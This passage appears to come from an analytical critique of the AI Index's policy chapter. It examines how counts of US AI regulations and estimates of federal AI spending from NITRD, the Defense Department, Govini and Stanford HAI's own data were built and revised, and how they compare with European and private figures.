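Stanford HAI counted 59 American regulations for 2024, more than twice the 25 for 2023. They came from 42 agencies, a figure that again counts departments and their parts separately. The Department of Health and Human Services led with 14. The Commerce Department and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which is part of Health and Human Services, followed with seven each. The new edition left the 2023 total unchanged, so a change of method probably does not explain the jump.

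The five examples in the 2025 edition differ greatly in legal force. Two are binding rules, one on exports of chip-making equipment and the other on American investment in sensitive technologies abroad. A third is an executive order on foreign access to Americans' personal data. The remaining two explain how existing law applies to AI. In a circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told employers that the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers algorithmic worker scores they buy from other companies. The Federal Election Commission explained that the ban on misrepresenting a campaign applies regardless of the technology used.

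The 2025 edition dropped the relevance grades, the expansive and restrictive labels, and the whole EU count, and the 2026 edition did not restore them. Without the grades, readers cannot tell how much of the jump in 2024 came from regulation of AI and how much from long documents about other subjects that mention it. Passing mentions made up 69% of the total in 2022 and 56% in 2023. If their share in 2024 was in the same range, between 33 and 41 of the 59 regulations mentioned AI only in passing.

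The EU count also ended at an unfortunate time. The data for 2024 would have been the first to include the AI Act.

### A flat total in 2025, with fewer agency rules

Stanford HAI counted 58 regulations for 2025 and described the pace as "steady", but the sources of the regulations changed greatly. The White House issued 28, more than the 23 listed for it in the 2024 edition for all of 2016 to 2023. That leaves about 30 for all other agencies.

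The White House can have issued at most seven regulations in 2024, because it ranked below Health and Human Services and no higher than Commerce. The other agencies therefore issued at least 52 that year, and their output fell by at least 40% in 2025.

Part of this fall is normal, because an outgoing administration hurries to finish its rules and a new one usually starts slowly. The total also fell in 2021, President Biden's first year. The figures may not be fully comparable, either. According to the 2026 edition, the White House has issued AI-related regulations every year since 2016, and the SEC issued its first in 2023 or later. In the 2024 edition, Homeland Security issued the only regulation of 2016, and the SEC issued one in 2022. But such small revisions are unlikely to explain a fall of more than 20 regulations.

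The White House's 28 AI-related regulations include orders meant to reduce regulation, such as President Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to American AI leadership and his December order against state AI laws. Others promote AI education in schools and exports of American AI systems. The count can therefore rise when a president tells agencies to regulate less.

### What deregulation removed

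Trump began with measures that affected all regulation. On his first day in office he paused rules that had not yet taken effect. On 31 January 2025 he told agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for every new one they proposed, with exceptions for areas such as national security. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on agencies to find and remove rules that held back AI.

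The most important AI rule that the new administration dropped was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department had issued in Biden's last week in office. It expanded licensing requirements for exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the administration announced that it would rescind it.

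In the same month, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circular on algorithmic scores, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In July, Trump revoked Biden's January order on building AI data centres on federal land.

Other documents in the counts were still in place after the first year. The Treasury kept its rule on outbound investment, and the Justice Department kept one that restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China and other "countries of concern". The SEC's cybersecurity rule and the copyright guidance also remained. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the requirement that a copyrighted work have a human author.

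The administration kept several restrictions aimed at China but withdrew both guidance on domestic AI use and an export rule that also covered friendly countries. Developers of AI models gained less from the repeals than the word "deregulation" suggests, because federal agencies had written few binding rules for them.

Repeals lower the AI Index's count of laws but not its count of regulations. The 2026 edition lists the diffusion rule among its examples for 2025, with a note that the government had rescinded it.

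## Figures for US public spending on AI

The chapter ends with data on what the US government spends on AI, and it has no equivalent for any other country. The figures come from three sources:

- The NITRD budget, the yearly tally of unclassified federal AI research, was $1.8 billion for fiscal 2023, with $1.9 billion requested for 2024.
- The Defense Department requested $1.8 billion for unclassified AI research, development and testing in 2024, up from $1.1 billion in 2023.
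- Govini, a private company that analyses federal purchasing, counted $3.3 billion in AI contracts and grants in 2023.

These amounts come from different stages of the budget process. The president requests money, and Congress enacts an appropriation, which may be larger or smaller. An agency then obligates the money by awarding a contract or grant, which legally commits it to pay, though the payments may take years. The Defense Department's $1.8 billion is a request, the NITRD figure for 2023 is enacted money, and Govini's $3.3 billion is awarded money. A US fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

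### The NITRD budget

The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme coordinates federal research on computing. The 2024 request included $531 million for AI at the National Science Foundation, the most of any agency, followed by $322 million at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and $285 million at the National Institutes of Health.

The $1.8 billion covers only what NITRD calls "Core AI", research that is mainly about AI. It leaves out "AI Crosscut", the AI part of projects in other fields, such as robotics or the management of large datasets. In the final accounts for fiscal 2023, core AI research came to $1.9 billion and the two categories together came to $3.1 billion. The request for 2024 was $1.9 billion for core AI and $1.2 billion for the crosscut, according to ExecutiveGov. The chapter's chart includes only the core figures.

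The AI Index notes that this budget more than tripled between 2018 and 2023. However, NITRD did not create its AI category until the fiscal 2020 request, after an executive order required agencies to account for AI research in a standard way. Some of the early growth may therefore come from better labelling.

The figure for a single year can change substantially, as it did for fiscal 2024. The request for core AI was $1.87 billion and the enacted amount $1.79 billion, but the final figure in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) was $2.24 billion, including $78 million in supplemental funds. The Energy Department and its nuclear security agency account for about half of the difference between the request and the final figure. It is unclear how much of the increase was new money and how much was existing work that agencies had begun to report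 as AI.

### Why the three figures cannot be added

The chapter's appendix wrongly calls the NITRD budget "nondefense". The 2024 request includes $322 million for DARPA and $274 million for the rest of the Defense Department, together almost a third of the total.

The Defense Department's request for AI was three times as large as these two lines combined, probably because it includes more of the later-stage development and testing of military systems. The department's request rose by 64% from 2023 to 2024, while the defence lines in the NITRD budget fell by 7% from the enacted level. The chapter does not list the projects behind the department's increase, so readers cannot tell whether the department planned much more AI work or applied the AI label more widely.

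Adding the three figures together would count many projects two or three times and still leave out classified work. For example, if DARPA plans a computer vision project, the planned cost can appear in both the NITRD budget and the Defense Department's request. Once DARPA signs a contract with a company to do the work, Govini can count the money again. Double counting also occurs when the National Science Foundation uses its NITRD money for a research grant.

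### How Govini sorts contracts

Govini starts with search terms for each branch of AI and drops those that return irrelevant contracts. It then sorts the text of contracts and grants with supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled. The company's specialists review the resulting categories. Each contract or grant goes in only one category, so a contract for a drone that recognises objects counts as either autonomy or computer vision.

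By this method, total spending rose by only 4% in 2023, but the categories changed far more. Spending on machine learning grew by 72% to $1.5 billion, and spending on autonomy fell by 56% to $0.55 billion. Govini also made what the AI Index calls "minor adjustments" to its classification that year, so some contracts may just have changed category. The appendix lists a fifth category, data integration, which is missing from the charts. Govini's separate figure for microelectronics, $3.9 billion in 2023, does not measure AI spending, because the government buys chips for many other purposes.

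Govini describes itself as a defence technology company, and its main product is software for officials who buy military equipment. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that it can find spending that official records miss. Its figures may still be right, but readers cannot check them because its method note gives neither the search terms nor an error rate.

### Three estimates for 2023

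For the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI replaced Govini's data with its own analysis of USAspending, the government's public database of awards. The team compiled a dictionary of AI terms, expanded it with words that appear in similar contexts, and searched contract and grant descriptions for these terms. Two language-analysis models scored the matches, and people checked the doubtful ones and all high-value contracts.

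The table compares the results with Govini's and with the revised estimates in the 2026 edition. Its third column covers other transaction agreements, which fall outside the normal purchasing rules and which the Defense Department often uses for prototypes. Amounts are in billions of dollars. The 2026 edition's figures for 2023 are differences between its cumulative totals.

| Estimate | Contracts, 2023 | Grants, 2023 | Other transaction agreements, 2023 | Total, 2013–23 |
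|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govini, in the 2024 edition | 1.68 | 1.58 | 0.06 | No figure |
| 2025 edition | 0.83 | 4.49 | Not separate | 24.98 |
| 2026 edition | 0.64 | 4.02 | 0.21 | 14.59 |

The 2025 edition reports half as much spending on AI contracts as Govini does, and almost three times as much on AI grants. Govini found that the government spent about the same amount on each. In Stanford HAI's count, 84% of the money went to grants, which makes the government look mainly like a funder of research.

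The method notes explain only part of the difference. Govini has a category for autonomy, which may include contracts that never mention AI. Stanford HAI could find only awards whose public descriptions contain one of its terms, and 27% of the contracts it matched, across all countries, had no dollar value. Its method for grants instead raised the total, because if one transaction matched, the team counted the whole award, including money from other years.

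Stanford HAI's grant figures appear too high as a measure of AI research when compared with the NITRD data. Agencies reported $3.1 billion for all AI research in 2023, including contract work, but the 2025 edition lists $4.5 billion in grants alone. The revised figures also appear too high, since they imply that the National Science Foundation awarded about $1.9 billion in AI-related grants in 2024. The foundation reported $550 million for core AI that year and $2.0 billion for all computing research. Many of the matched grants probably fund research in medicine or other sciences that uses machine learning as a tool.

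### Why the long-run total fell

The 2025 edition reports about $25 billion in US contracts and grants for AI in 2013–23. The 2026 edition reports $20.4 billion for 2013–24, although it covers an extra year and adds other transaction agreements. Its total for 2013–23 is $14.6 billion, 42% lower than the 2025 edition's figure.

Stanford HAI attributes the reduction to a change in how it counts multi-year awards. Suppose an agency gives a hospital $1 million a year from 2014, and the hospital adds a machine learning project in 2021. The old method counted all the money since 2014 as AI spending, but the new one counts only the money from 2021 on. As agencies added AI work to more existing awards, the old method increasingly inflated the figures for earlier years.

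The numbers fit this explanation. The estimate for 2023 fell from $5.3 billion to $4.9 billion, while the total for 2013–22 fell by about half, from $19.7 billion to $9.7 billion. Stanford HAI also changed its source for contracts, which may explain some of the remaining difference. The new method is better, but it still counts all later funding under an award, even if AI is a small part of the work. It also makes growth since 2013 look steeper, and some of that growth probably comes from researchers and agencies mentioning AI more often.

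### Federal research and defence spending since 2024

Core AI research in the NITRD budget rose to an estimated $2.36 billion in fiscal 2025. For 2026, President Trump requested $1.83 billion, 22% less. He proposed cutting core AI research by a quarter at the National Science Foundation, by 41% at the National Institutes of Health and by 23% across the defence lines. Including the crosscut, the 2026 request came to $2.8 billion, compared with $3.3 billion requested for 2025.

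The administration first presented its plans differently. In May 2025, Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported that the request would hold funding for AI and quantum initiatives level while cutting the National Science Foundation by 56%. The later figures from NITRD show that AI research would also be cut, though by less than the 33% for federal computing research as a whole. Congress rejected most of the cut to the foundation in January 2026, so actual AI funding for 2026 is probably well above the request.

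The Defense Department requested $1.8 billion for AI again in fiscal 2025. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. This category is much wider and includes the drones and uncrewed boats themselves, so the difference does not show a sevenfold increase in AI research.

Contract data show rapid growth in military AI, but the size of the growth depends heavily on the measure. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counted new federal contracts with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in their descriptions. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under the contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, up from $675 million under those from January 2022 to September 2023. The total grew about elevenfold, but the monthly rate grew about sevenfold because the later period is about ten months longer. The later contracts could be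 worth up to $91.8 billion, with the Defense Department accounting for 99% of that. The government had committed only 8% of the $91.8 billion and may never spend the rest.

### European contracts

Stanford HAI estimates that European countries awarded $3.7 billion in AI contracts in 2013–24. Britain accounted for $1.6 billion, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. The European total is not comparable with the $3.9 billion in American contracts over the same period. The American figure consists of money that agencies had committed, while many European contracts are long-term purchasing arrangements for which the public record has only a maximum value.

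The European data also exclude grants, which made up 78% of the American total, so they omit the money that the EU awards through research programmes such as Horizon Europe. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI warned against direct comparisons between countries for this reason, but it also concluded from contracts alone that Europe was closing the gap with the United States. The figures also change between editions. Britain's total for 2013–23 doubled from $568 million in the 2025 edition to about $1.1 billion in the 2026 one, and the method note does not explain why.

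The data are more useful for showing who buys AI. In 2023 the Defense Department accounted for 75% of the value of American AI contracts, while defence bodies accounted for less than 1% in Europe.

### Public and private investment

Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) compares $20.4 billion in US public investment over 2013–24 with $285.9 billion in US private investment in 2025. The private figure is 14 times as large, despite covering one year instead of twelve. It is almost 50 times the roughly $5.9 billion that the government awarded in 2024.

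The private figure comes from Quid, a data company that finds AI companies by searching business descriptions for terms such as "machine learning" and adds up what they raised from investors. That total includes money these companies spend on things other than AI, and it leaves out what large technology companies spend from their own revenue. The public figure leaves out classified work and, judging by the NITRD data, probably counts many grants in which AI plays a small part. These problems make the exact ratio unreliable, but the public figure would have to be almost 50 times too low for the government to match private investors.
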